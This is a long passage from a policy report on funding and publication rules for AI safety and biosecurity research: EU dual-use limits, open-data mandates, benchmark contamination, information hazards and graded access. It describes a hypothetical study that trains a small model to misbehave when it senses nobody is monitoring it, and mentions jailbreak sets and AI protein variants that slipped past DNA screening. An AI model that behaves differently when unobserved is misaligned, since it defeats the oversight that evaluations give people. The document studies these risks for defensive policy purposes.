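Article 20(1) allows classified research outside the EU only in countries that have a security agreement with it. The United States has had one since 2007, but the American researchers would still need any clearance the tasks required. In practice, the university would probably work on the software and the public tasks, while cleared Europeans handled the real flaws.

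The team would also have to run the tested models on an approved system for the classified tasks, which is easiest with open-weight models. It might therefore never test many of the best closed models on these tasks, which are the most realistic part of the test.

Misiak suggests three ways to protect sensitive information: restrict who gets it, include less detail, or use an invented scenario. An invented grid with invented flaws seems the best choice for most of this project. The American partner could then do a full share of the work, and the consortium could hold back a few real flaws to check the results against.

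### Which calls have used these limits

*Horizon Europe eligibility specificities*, a guide from Luxembourg's innovation agency, Luxinnovation, indicates that only a few calls use Article 22(5), including some in space research. HaDEA, which manages some of these projects, notes that certain space topics restrict who may participate, and that countries may want to restrict access to the results of other space topics.

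The best-known dispute was over a 2021 draft of the program's first work plan, which would have kept Israel, Switzerland and the UK out of some quantum technology and space projects. Researchers and several governments objected, and the final plan was less strict on quantum research. Similar restrictions could apply to AI safety research if officials decide that tests of frontier models are a strategic asset. Excluding the UK would be especially awkward because so much of Europe's expertise in these tests is there.

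In June 2026 the European Innovation Council (EIC), the part of Horizon Europe that supports risky inventions and new companies, opened a €100 million defense scheme that also covers AI, as reported in Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence*. Its participation limits are stricter than those in most calls. The scheme was the program's first for defense and required a change in the law.

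### The argument over dual-use research

"Dual-use" here means having both civil and military uses. In January 2024 the Commission published a white paper with three options for funding such research after 2027:

- keep civil and defense research apart, but make better use of the existing programs
- drop the civil-only rule in selected parts of the next Horizon program
- create a separate fund for dual-use research

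University associations generally preferred to keep the programs apart. They worried about losing foreign partners and about extra security rules for research that had been open. Some universities would also have trouble taking part, including dozens in Germany with "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research.

Russia's war in Ukraine strengthened the case for EU support of defense companies. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which lawmakers adopted that December, argues that small defense companies have more trouble raising money than companies in other industries, and that existing EU programs, including the European Defence Fund, lack the scale, flexibility or speed to help them.

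The regulation made a narrow exception to the civil-only rule for the EIC Accelerator, which funds start-ups and other small companies. The Accelerator's ordinary support can now go to products with potential military uses, as long as the project also advances a civil use. Its scheme for growing companies can invest in critical defense technologies, but only in companies based in the EU, Ukraine or an associated member of the European Economic Area, such as Norway. If a company or government from elsewhere controls the company, the country where it is based must approve guarantees that the funding won't harm European security. British start-ups can't take part, although the UK is associated with Horizon Europe.

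AI is among the eligible fields, and companies can apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*. A start-up that detects tampering in AI models could therefore get EU money while planning to sell to hospitals and armies. A university safety group can't use the exception because the Accelerator funds companies.

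### The program for 2028–2034

In July 2025, the Commission proposed the next Horizon program, which would have a budget of €175 billion and allow dual-use projects. Research ministers accepted such projects that September but wanted limits on them (Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*). Two weeks later, Members of the European Parliament raised concerns about allowing them (Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of 'Horizon Europe' 2028-2034 proposal*).

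On June 26, 2026, the member states agreed on most of their position. Their text, the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), would make the program "dual-use by design". Some calls would be exclusively for dual-use technologies, and open calls could support dual-use work too. The EIC could spend part of its budget on defense-focused innovation, but the governments haven't agreed on the maximum share. The text also defines research security to cover the unwanted transfer of knowledge, foreign interference in research and the use of research to violate fundamental rights.

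Support among the governments seems broad. Austria, which isn't a NATO member, said it supported opening the program to research with both civil and military uses (Council of the EU, *Statement by the Republic of Austria*, 2026). The European University Association (EUA, 2026) thought the governments' text improved on the Commission's proposal in several ways but remained concerned about the program's governance, implementation and openness.

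Parliament's industry and research committee had planned to vote on the next Horizon plan in September but did not approve its version, which asks for €200 billion, until November 10. The vote was 67 to 1, with 18 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reported that the full Parliament still had to approve the position, and that talks could start once the governments had also agreed on funding. Parliament was still debating the EU's long-term budget in late November, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The civil-only rule therefore still covers most of Horizon Europe, and the dual-use terms for 2028 could change.

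A study for Parliament's technology panel, due to be presented on November 26, argues that the next budget should prioritize dual-use technologies, including AI. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026), co-author Nadine Whelpton said that Europe is good at the science but relatively weak at turning it into industry. Whelpton named a shortage of risk capital for growing companies as the main obstacle. This is a good argument for the EIC's investments, but a weaker one for ending the civil-only rule in university research, where by this account Europe already does well.

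The best AI safety reason to end the rule is that armies use AI too. Under the current rule, a university can't use a civil Horizon grant to study whether soldiers trust a targeting system too much. But dual-use money may come with tighter limits on foreign partners. The 2025 regulation lets officials restrict participation even in the Accelerator's ordinary dual-use projects, on the grounds that these could affect Europe's strategic interests. If the next program treats tests of AI agents as dual-use and applies similar limits, the American university in the hacking example could lose its place even if every task used an invented power grid.

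## Open-access and data-sharing mandates

Horizon Europe grants require teams to make their papers free to read, even when the grant also requires them to keep a particular result secret. Large public funders in the United States and the UK have similar open-access rules. Most of these mandates govern how researchers publish, not whether they do, and they don't force a government tester such as CAISI to release results it has decided to withhold.

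### What a grantee must release

The American rules come from a White House memorandum, *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research* (Nelson, 2022). It asked agencies to end, by December 31, 2025, the 12-month delay that earlier policy had allowed before a federally funded paper became free to read. It also covers the data behind a paper, which it defines as the factual material that scientists would accept as good enough to validate and replicate the findings. The definition excludes laboratory notebooks, preliminary analyses, drafts and messages between colleagues.

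The memorandum binds researchers only through each agency's own policy, and some agencies are late. SPARC, an open-access advocacy group, reported in May 2026 that new policies were in effect at most agencies, including NSF, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy. The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and NIST had not published theirs. The Pentagon sponsors much of the AI assurance work at federal research centers, and CAISI is part of NIST, so the mandate is weakest at some of the agencies most involved in sensitive AI testing.

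The table compares four sets of rules in force in late 2026.

| Funder | Papers | Data | Code | Accepted reasons for an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, for awards since January 22, 2026 | Journal, conference and workshop papers, in NSF's repository by the day of publication | All data supporting a paper, at publication | Expected within a reasonable time | Privacy, the validity of results and researchers' legitimate interests, among others |
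| NIH | Journal papers, free in PubMed Central on the day of publication | Whatever the approved plan promises, by publication or the end of the award, whichever is first | No general requirement | Legal, ethical or technical factors |
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | Journal papers and many conference papers, free at once | A statement of where the data are and how to get them | Part of the material that the statement can cover | Commercial confidentiality and sensitive personal data, for example |
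| Horizon Europe | Peer-reviewed papers, free at once | Open by default, in a trusted repository | Details of any tools needed to check the results | Legitimate interests, and other duties under the grant agreement |

Coverage of conference papers matters because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026) explicitly covers them. NIH's *The National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* (2024) applies only to journals, though its definition of a journal might include some conference proceedings. Columbia University's *NIH Public Access Policy Changes* notes that NIH moved the policy's start date up to July 1, 2025, and that the policy also covers papers from older awards.

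Depositing a manuscript with NSF or NIH is free, but the journal may object. Shaw (2026), in *Ready to Publish?*, writes that few journals let authors share the accepted manuscript immediately, and that some charge as much as $12,850 to make an article free to read. A proposed federal rule would stop researchers from paying such fees with grant money. These restrictions and fees affect AI safety researchers less than biologists, because the main machine learning conferences already put their papers online for free.

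The *UK Research and Innovation open access policy* normally requires a license that lets anyone reuse the paper if they credit the authors. Papers must also include a data statement, even when there are no data or nobody outside the team may see them. UKRI also has a new data policy, but its research councils' existing policies apply to funding opportunities launched before April 1, 2027.

NIH may soon go further. On December 3, 2026, its director, Jay Bhattacharya, said NIH would propose that all researchers it supports share their results as preprints, complete drafts that haven't been peer reviewed. His reason was that many manuscripts appear late or never. AI researchers mostly post preprints already, but for work on dangerous biology, the proposal could remove one of the few points at which an outsider reads a paper before the public does.

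### How a team gets an exception

Horizon Europe's rule for data is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". According to the European Research Executive Agency's *Open science in Horizon Europe*, a team may keep results closed if openness would harm its legitimate interests, such as selling a product, or would break another obligation in the grant agreement. Security conditions are obligations of this kind, so they override the open-data rules if, for example, officials have marked a list of unrepaired power-grid flaws as sensitive.

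The team still has to explain its decisions in a data management plan, which lists what data the project will produce, where they will go and who may use them. The *Horizon Europe Open Science Guide* gives the sixth month of the project as the deadline. For the hacking test in the Dutch, German and Estonian example, a sensible plan would treat each dataset separately, as the security conditions do, because closing all of them over one dangerous file would not keep the data as open as possible.

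American policy also accepts security as a reason to limit data sharing. Nelson's memorandum includes security in its list of possible limits, and a footnote adds national security concerns. The memorandum also encourages agencies to look for options between publication and secrecy, such as a secure data center, an agreement users must sign, or a version without the sensitive variables. Genetics provides a precedent, since NIH (2025) cited national security risks when it proposed changes to its rules for human genomic data.

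Neither NSF's nor NIH's short list of grounds for limiting data sharing mentions dangerous AI outputs, so an applicant has to fit them under a broader heading. NSF's list is only a set of examples. At NIH, "ethical" would be the natural choice. Harvard Medical School's *Can I make my data available only upon request?* lists reasons that NIH generally wouldn't accept, including that the dataset is small or that few people will want it.

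The decision usually lies with the funder's staff, who work from the researchers' own account of the risk:

- At NSF, the plan is part of the proposal, and reviewers consider it along with the science. A later exception needs the program officer's written approval if it changes the project's objectives or scope.
- At NIH, program staff assess the plan, while outside reviewers may comment only on its budget. NIH (2020) makes the approved plan a condition of the award and can end the award if the team ignores it.
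- In the UK, the researchers write the data statement and UKRI monitors compliance. The University of Cambridge's *What does EPSRC want me to do with my research data?* advises researchers to explain any restriction in the paper or in the description of the data. EPSRC is the research council that funds most British computer science.
- In Horizon Europe, the team justifies the closure in its plan, which it submits to the Commission.

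Cummings (2026), in *NIH Just Replaced the Data Management & Sharing Plan*, a post on the website of a grant-writing software company, reports that six yes-or-no questions replaced NIH's narrative plan in May. The change would save time on routine projects, but NIH may now get less explanation of why some data, such as a set of jailbreaks, should stay private.

None of these policies seems to give an outsider a way to appeal when a team withholds data. Freedom of information law offers a partial substitute. In the United States, it covers a grantee's data only if the government used the published findings in making a rule with legal force, and few AI safety papers have led to such a rule. In Britain, people can request data directly from universities, and a regulator reviews refusals. In 2016, a tribunal upheld the regulator's order that Queen Mary University of London release anonymized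 data from PACE, a disputed trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome. Critics then applied the trial's original definition of recovery and found much lower recovery rates than the published ones. A requester might also get an AI test this way, unless one of the law's exemptions applied.

### Questions, transcripts, code and weights

The professor in the earlier example asked NSF to fund a study of whether language models behave differently when they can detect that they are being tested. The project produces 1,000 test questions, thousands of transcripts of the models' answers, software that runs the test, and a small model the team trained to misbehave when its input suggests that nobody is monitoring it.

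The transcripts count as data because they record what the models did and another team would need them to check the grading. NSF expects them to be shared at publication. Some may contain harmful answers, but the professor is supposed to justify any exceptions in the proposal, before the models have answered anything. The practical solution is to propose a procedure, such as having two experts read the flagged transcripts and withhold those that give usable instructions for serious harm.

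NIH's definition of the accepted manuscript includes supplemental material, so a transcript that an NIH-funded team attaches to its paper also goes into PubMed Central. To keep it out, the team would have to remove it or replace it with a summary before the journal accepts the paper.

The test questions are also data under any reasonable reading, because nobody can repeat the experiment without them. NSF expects researchers to share software too, but evaluation code is easier to share because it is usually harmless with the questions removed.

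Trained weights are the hardest case, and no policy in the table mentions them. The misbehaving model is arguably among the "other supporting materials" that NSF expects researchers to share. If the team built the model from an open-weight one, they can probably release it under the original license. If they trained it through a company's online service, they may never have had the weights to share.

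Weights can also expose training data, because models sometimes memorize passages. NIH has issued guidance on protecting restricted human genomic data when researchers develop generative models. The same concern applies to a classifier trained on dangerous transcripts, so a team that withholds the transcripts should check what can be recovered from the weights before posting them.

Withholding data can also bring them under US export controls, so an American team should check whether it needs a license before sharing them with a colleague abroad.

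### Why published tests wear out

Published test questions can end up in a model's training data and raise its score without improving its ability, a problem researchers call contamination. This can happen without cheating, because people copy popular tests into papers, forums and code repositories.

The size of the effect depends on how many questions leaked. If a model would normally answer a share *p* correctly, and it has memorized the answers to a share *c* of the test, its expected score is

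*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

A model with a true ability of 60% that has memorized a quarter of the questions will score 70%.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for contamination, which occurs when a test's problems end up in a model's training data. They wrote about 1,200 new problems to match the style and difficulty of a popular public test, then gave both sets to many models. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Those more likely to reproduce the public test's text also tended to have bigger gaps, which points to memorization. But the best models of the time showed little sign of it, so contamination isn't a good reason to dismiss every high score.

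For safety tests, the direction of the error matters. Contamination in a test of dangerous knowledge makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which wastes effort but is fairly safe. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, contamination can make the model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned the right response only to those particular requests. The problem is even worse for the professor's study, which is about whether a model can recognize a test, because a model that has read the questions may recognize it for that reason alone.

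One remedy is a held-out set of questions that the researchers never publish. Suppose the professor splits the 1,000 questions at random, publishes 800 and keeps 200 private. If a later model scores 70% on the public questions and 60% on the private ones, the 10-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points, so memorization is a likely explanation. With only 50 private questions, the margin would be about 14 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

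Held-out questions seem to conflict with the mandates, since they are data behind a published paper. NSF's rules offer a good basis for an exception, because they list "the validity of results" as an example of a reason for one, and a private set exists to protect that validity. EPSRC's *Policy framework on research data* similarly states that inappropriate release shouldn't damage the research process. A limited exception is easier to justify. The professor could publish examples, explain how the team wrote the questions, let another university inspect the private set, and release the set once it is too easy to be useful.

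Private test sets can also leak. Testing a closed model usually requires sending the questions to the developer's computers, so researchers need a promise that the company won't keep them or train on them. Some public tests instead include a "canary", a unique string that developers can search for to exclude the file from their training data. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 language model tests, has one. Adding a canary is free, but it works only if developers look for it and people who copy the questions don't delete it.

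### Publication terms in AI safety grants

NSF grants for AI safety have the same publication terms as NSF grants for astronomy. Those terms also apply to private money distributed through NSF. In 2023 the agency started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with support from Open Philanthropy, a large AI safety donor now called Coefficient Giving. Applicants dealt with NSF, so its sharing rules applied, although at the time these still allowed a 12-month delay before papers had to be free to read.

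Open-access requirements vary among grants from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is part of a government department, not UKRI, and UKRI's open-access policy applies only to papers that must acknowledge UKRI funding. A grant from AISI alone therefore doesn't trigger the policy. AISI ran its first round of systemic safety grants in 2024 with EPSRC and Innovate UK, both parts of UKRI, so the policy may well cover papers from those projects. For Innovate UK projects involving a business and an academic partner, the policy applies only if the partners decide to publish.

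Some philanthropic mandates are at least as strict as public ones. Since 2025, the Gates Foundation, which mainly funds global health and development, has expected grantees to post preprints under a license that allows reuse and to release the underlying data at the same time, subject to ethical and legal limits. A Gates grantee testing a medical chatbot would therefore have to share results earlier than an NSF grantee. The foundation no longer pays journals' open-access fees.

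Specialist AI safety donors more often settle the terms in individual agreements, which outsiders rarely see. In one known case, a private board had to authorize publication of Hong and colleagues' trial, which is almost the reverse of the Gates policy. Such a donor can fit the terms to the danger of the work, which a general mandate does badly. But it can also agree to suppress an embarrassing result, and critics would have no public rule to cite.

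### Measured benefits of openness

The best experiment on open access found no increase in citations, the benefit most often claimed for it. In *Open access, readership, citations* (2011), Philip Davis randomly made 712 of 3,245 articles in 36 journals free to read. The free articles had more downloads and reached more readers in the first year, but after three years they had no more citations than the others. Studies without random assignment tend to find a citation advantage, perhaps because authors are more eager to make their better papers free.

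The evidence on open data is observational. *Data reuse and the open data citation advantage* (Piwowar and Vision, 2013) compared 10,555 papers on gene activity and found that those with public data had about 9% more citations, after adjusting for differences such as the journal and the number of authors. It also estimated that other teams had reused at least 20% of the datasets deposited between 2003 and 2007. The reuse finding is more valuable because reuse avoids paying for the same work twice.

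Openness also lets people find mistakes, if the data are usable. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues (2018) studied the psychology journal *Cognition* before and after it made data sharing mandatory. The share of papers reporting available data rose from 25% to 78%, but only 62% of the datasets reported as available under the mandate were complete and understandable. The team then tried to reproduce the main numbers in 35 papers with usable data. It succeeded for 22, 11 of them only with the authors' help, and could not reproduce at least one number in each of the other 13.

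Researchers often fail to keep promises to share data on request. Mirko Gabelica and colleagues (2022) requested data from 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had said they would share it, and only about 7% did. An AI safety team that restricts its transcripts to "qualified researchers on request" may therefore have closed them in practice. A named repository, with someone whose job is to answer requests, would be much more credible.

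These findings carry over to safety evaluations unevenly. Code reuse probably carries over well, because one group can easily run another's test on a new model. Question reuse carries over less well, because a public test gets worse as models train on it, whereas a gene dataset from 2005 is as accurate as ever. Replication is also difficult because companies withdraw and change their models. While Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, nobody outside Anthropic could have repeated an experiment on it, even if the questions and code were public. Outside researchers could still have regraded the original transcripts, which makes transcripts perhaps the most valuable output for a safety team to share, and the one most likely to need an exception.

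## When publication could cause harm: information hazards and graded access

A safety team that gets an exception to a data-sharing rule still has to decide what to do with the material it holds back. It can describe the material in general terms, show it to a few people it trusts, or hand it to the government. Biologists have argued about this longer than AI researchers have, so most of the rules and working examples come from biology.

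### Hazardous data, ideas and attention

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, lists about 30 ways in which true information can cause harm. Three of them matter most to someone deciding whether to publish a safety result:

- A **data hazard** comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A tested set of prompts that defeats a model's safeguards is an AI equivalent.
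- An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea, even without the details. Sometimes it is enough to show that something is possible, because others will then try to copy it.
- An **attention hazard** comes from pointing at facts that are already public. An attacker has countless options, and a report on the most promising ones saves a lot of searching.

Redaction can remove a data hazard, but it does little to hide an idea that the rest of the paper gives away. It can also make an attention hazard worse, because an enemy who notices the gap may conclude that the missing part is valuable. Bostrom's example of secrecy backfiring is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

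Bostrom catalogues these harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness. His typology can help a funder notice a risk, but the funder still has to decide whether the risk justifies secrecy.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. NIH had funded both groups, partly to learn which mutations health agencies should watch for.

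The dispute began after the experiments were finished and the papers had been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government asked the journals to do this. It could not easily order them to, because NIH had funded the work as ordinary unclassified research and Fouchier's laboratory was in the Netherlands.

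The journals were willing to cut the details if the government found a way to supply them to scientists who needed them, but it never did. Flu laboratories in many countries wanted the list of mutations, and nobody had agreed on who would vet the laboratories. Export controls might have applied to the withheld details, and freedom of information law might have forced the government to release any copy it kept. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta that September, so some of the information was already public.

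In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favored full publication after a delay. The US board reviewed revised versions in March and reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had used a stronger tool than the US government by requiring Fouchier to obtain an export license before submitting the final paper, which he did under protest.

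Partial redaction failed mainly because nobody had built a system for sharing the redacted part. It also came too late to contain the idea hazard, because news reports had already revealed that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Nobody seems to have misused either paper since, but this is weak support for publishing, because an attack would be unlikely in any given decade even if the papers had made one several times easier.

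The US government responded by moving the review earlier. A March 2012 policy required agencies to look for "dual-use research of concern" in the work they fund and to weigh its risks and benefits. A second policy gave universities their own review duties, and Federal Register (2014) describes how the two fit together. Once a project was over, an agency could still do little except classify the results, stop funding further work, or ask the authors to make redactions.

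### What US policy covers now

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) was meant to replace those rules with a single system in May 2025. It required reviews of risky experiments with pathogens and included a short passage on computational work, including AI. That passage encouraged universities to oversee projects that could produce a model capable of directly enabling the design of a pandemic pathogen, and to plan how to share the results and datasets. Following it was voluntary, but it was the part of the policy closest to AI safety research.

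President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called for suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat. It also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026, more than ten months late.

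| Document | Risky experiments | Purely computational work |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 policy, since replaced | Review before and during the work | Voluntary oversight |
| Order of May 2025 | Suspension of federal funding | Not mentioned |
| Policy of July 2026 | Ban on federal funding; outside review of borderline projects | Allowed, unless it involves a country, institution or person "of concern" |

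Under the July policy, a federally funded team may use AI to design a new biological agent on a computer. The ban or outside review applies only if the proposal includes plans to make the agent. For the computational part, the White House will convene a group to monitor developments at the intersection of AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) also noted that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects. The 2024 voluntary guidance is gone, so the government now asks less of computational researchers, although their tools are far more capable than before.

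Under the policy, research counts as dangerous only if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The definition says these could include an information hazard, which is Bostrom's term, but doesn't explain what it means. Researchers must also consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks when they judge their own proposals, and the policy doesn't define those terms either.

Under the policy, a team with a borderline project must write a risk mitigation plan, which can include warning a journal before submission and limiting how the team shares information. The plan becomes a condition of the grant, but the policy gives agencies no general veto over papers. Universities must also avoid publicly releasing information that compromises national security or the security of life sciences research. This requirement appears in a passage about oversight and reporting, so it may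 not be aimed at scientific papers, but its wording is broad enough to cover them.

A team that fails to recognize and report banned research can lose its grant and up to five years of federal life sciences funding. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

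Much of the system was still being set up in late 2026. Agencies had until October 18 to set up a single outside review body and until November 17 to issue guidance. Universities have until January 16, 2027, to form review committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until NIH sets its own requirements, and the NIH policy page still listed the pause in September.

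### How graded access worked for AI-designed toxins

Graded access means sorting material by how dangerous it is and giving the riskier parts only to vetted people. The H5N1 papers had no such system, but a *Science* paper on AI and DNA screening did.

Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check orders for sequences that encode known toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a companion paper, describes DNA synthesis as a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes physical. The software mostly checks for resemblance to known threats, but an AI protein-design tool can write a sequence that looks different and might still produce a protein that works the same way.

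Bruce Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested this weakness and then managed what they had learned. Wittmann and several of the others work at Microsoft. The project went roughly like this:

1. **Find the weakness.** The team used AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, all on computers, and ran them through four screening programs. Thousands got through.
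2. **Tell the people who can fix it.** The team worked privately with the makers of the software and with DNA companies before publishing.
3. **Fix it.** Developers updated their programs, which then caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.
4. **Sort the material.** The team put its data and code into tiers, from fairly harmless summaries to the sequences and the software that produced them.
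5. **Publish the safe part.** The paper appeared in October 2025 with the method and the overall results.
6. **Give the rest to a third party.** The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the sensitive tiers. An applicant states their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
7. **Bind the users.** Successful applicants sign an agreement, which includes a duty not to pass the material on.
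8. **Plan for the end.** The arrangement allows IBBIS to release material once the danger has passed, and provides for a successor if IBBIS closes.

Having a third party control access to the data removes a conflict of interest, because Microsoft could otherwise refuse a rival or critic who wanted to check its work. A government agency holding the data might face the freedom of information and export problems that arose in 2012. IBBIS can still make bad decisions, and an applicant it rejects can't challenge the decision in court, as someone denied a public records request can.

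The evidence is also limited because the researchers didn't make the proteins. They can't know how many variants would be toxic, and finding out would mean producing toxins. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, raised the harder problem that screening looks for known proteins of concern, while future AI tools might create harmful proteins with no known counterpart.

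The case was also unusually suited to graded access because a few companies could fix the weakness, they were willing to cooperate, and a large company could afford the arrangement. A university team that finds a new jailbreak for open-weight models has no one to notify who could fix every copy, because the developer can't update the ones people have already downloaded.

### Proposals to restrict training data

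Wittmann's team restricted the results of a safety test, while others want to restrict the data that goes into biological AI models. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that governments and research funders limit access to a narrow set of new pathogen data, mainly measurements that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. The limits would get stricter as the risk increased, and nearly all other biological data would stay open. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) compared it to how institutions handle sensitive health records.

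The proposal rests on good evidence that biological models depend heavily on their data. The models ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left certain viral data out of training. But this doesn't show that withholding new data will hinder a determined group, because a great deal of viral data is already public, and anyone with the weights of an open model can train it further on whatever data they have.

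*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, raises the most awkward objection, which is that restricting data could delay the response to an outbreak. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and Moderna had settled on its vaccine design two days later. The proposal might have left the genome itself open. But laboratories also posted measurements of which mutations helped the virus escape antibodies. Those measurements helped others judge new variants, and they are close to the kind of data the proposal would restrict. An emergency exception would help only if someone could approve it within days.

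Developers could also grade access to the models themselves. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit that helped found IBBIS, sorts biological AI tools by risk and describes how a developer could verify users' identities and decide whether they are legitimate. This approach works only if the developer keeps the model weights private, but it lets the developer see how people use a tool and cut off anyone who misuses it, which nobody can do with a downloaded dataset.

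### Publish, summarize, grade access or classify?

| Response | Who can check the result | Who can fix the weakness | How long secrecy lasts | What happens after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Anyone | Anyone | No secrecy | Nothing is left to leak |
| Summarize | The team, and perhaps its reviewers | People the team warns privately | Until the team releases the details or someone else works them out | The team can publish the rest, and usually has no legal remedy |
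| Grade access | Approved users | Approved users and those the team warns | Until the keeper moves the material to a lower tier | The keeper can act against users who broke their agreement, but not against strangers |
| Classify | Cleared people with a need to know | The same people, and anyone given an unclassified version | Ten years by default, and up to 25 or longer for some subjects | The information stays classified, so officials still can't discuss it openly |

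Publishing everything is the best way to find mistakes and fix weaknesses, especially when nobody knows in advance who can help. A flu laboratory in Vietnam or a graduate student in Brazil may spot what a selected group of experts missed. But publication is irreversible, and AI makes it riskier. A dangerous protocol in an obscure journal used to reach only people who could find and understand it. Now it may end up in a model's training data, and a beginner can use the model to understand it.

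A summary is free to publish and doesn't require anyone to control access. GAO's report on chatbots and attack planning told Congress that the safeguards had failed, but left out the plans. However, readers have to trust the author. A summary can also have the drawbacks of both openness and secrecy, because it reveals the idea and draws attention to it but withholds the evidence others need to check it. If a laboratory announces that a model gives "significant" help with a biological weapon and withholds everything else, other researchers can't tell whether the danger is serious or the test was badly designed.

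Graded access is attractive because it gives the details to the people who can use them for defense. Its weakness is that every approved user is another possible leak. If each of *n* groups has a chance *p* of leaking in a year, and the groups are independent, the chance of at least one leak within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If 20 groups hold copies and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking them (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is 18% in the first year and 63% within five. The keeper can lower the risk by letting users run their analyses on its own computers instead of sending out copies. Graded access can also be unfair, because a committee will find it easier to approve a professor at Stanford than an independent researcher in Lagos, even if the researcher in Lagos has the better idea.

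Classification is the only response backed by criminal penalties and background checks, and the only one that lets testers compare a model's answers with a government's own secrets. The case for classifying nuclear weapons design is overwhelming. Classifying the toxin study would have been disastrous, because the people who fixed the screening software worked for private companies, and most of them would presumably have waited months for a clearance or been ineligible for one. It was probably not an option anyway, since the government didn't own or control Microsoft's results.

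How a team releases a dangerous finding should depend mostly on who can fix the problem. If a few known companies can, the team should tell them first and publish once they have acted, with graded access for whatever remains dangerous. If everyone who runs a piece of software has to fix it, secrecy helps protect the public from attackers but also keeps users from fixing the weakness, so early publication looks better. If nobody can fix it, a summary may be the most that the team should release. Classification makes most sense when the result depends on facts that are already secret.

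### One benchmark, four sources of money

Consider a benchmark of 1,000 questions that tests whether AI models can help with virology experiments. Outside experts sort the questions and decide that 900 cover ordinary laboratory knowledge, while the answers to the other 100 could help someone cause serious harm. The rules on sharing depend on who paid for the work:

| Source of money | The 900 ordinary questions | The 100 hazardous questions | Who decides |
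|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation grant | Whatever the team and the foundation agree | The same, subject to export law | The team and the foundation |
| NIH grant | Public by the time of the paper or the end of the award, whichever is first, if the plan promises it | Closed or under graded access, if the approved plan allows it | NIH staff, working from the team's plan |
| EU grant | Public, in a trusted repository | Only people on an approved list, or cleared people if officials classify them | The European Commission, with advice from national experts |
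| National-laboratory contract | Whatever the Department of Energy clears for release | Probably government users and approved partners only | The Department of Energy |

If a foundation funds the work, the team could post all 1,000 questions immediately or copy the IBBIS arrangement for the dangerous ones. It should first check whether sending withheld answers abroad requires an export license and whether the university would let the foundation block publication.

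Under an NIH grant, the team would have to justify in its data plan why it is withholding the 100 questions, and keep them out of the paper's supplement. The July 2026 policy wouldn't ban the benchmark, because writing and grading questions involves no work with a biological agent, but the lead researcher would still have to attest to this in writing. This conclusion could change if the team added a partner in a country of concern or altered a pathogen to check a disputed answer.

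The EU team has less freedom once the grant is signed. If the Commission marks the 100 questions as sensitive, the team can't choose on its own to share them with an outside safety institute, even if the request is reasonable. The 900 ordinary questions and the overall scores could still be public, so most researchers would have some material to use.

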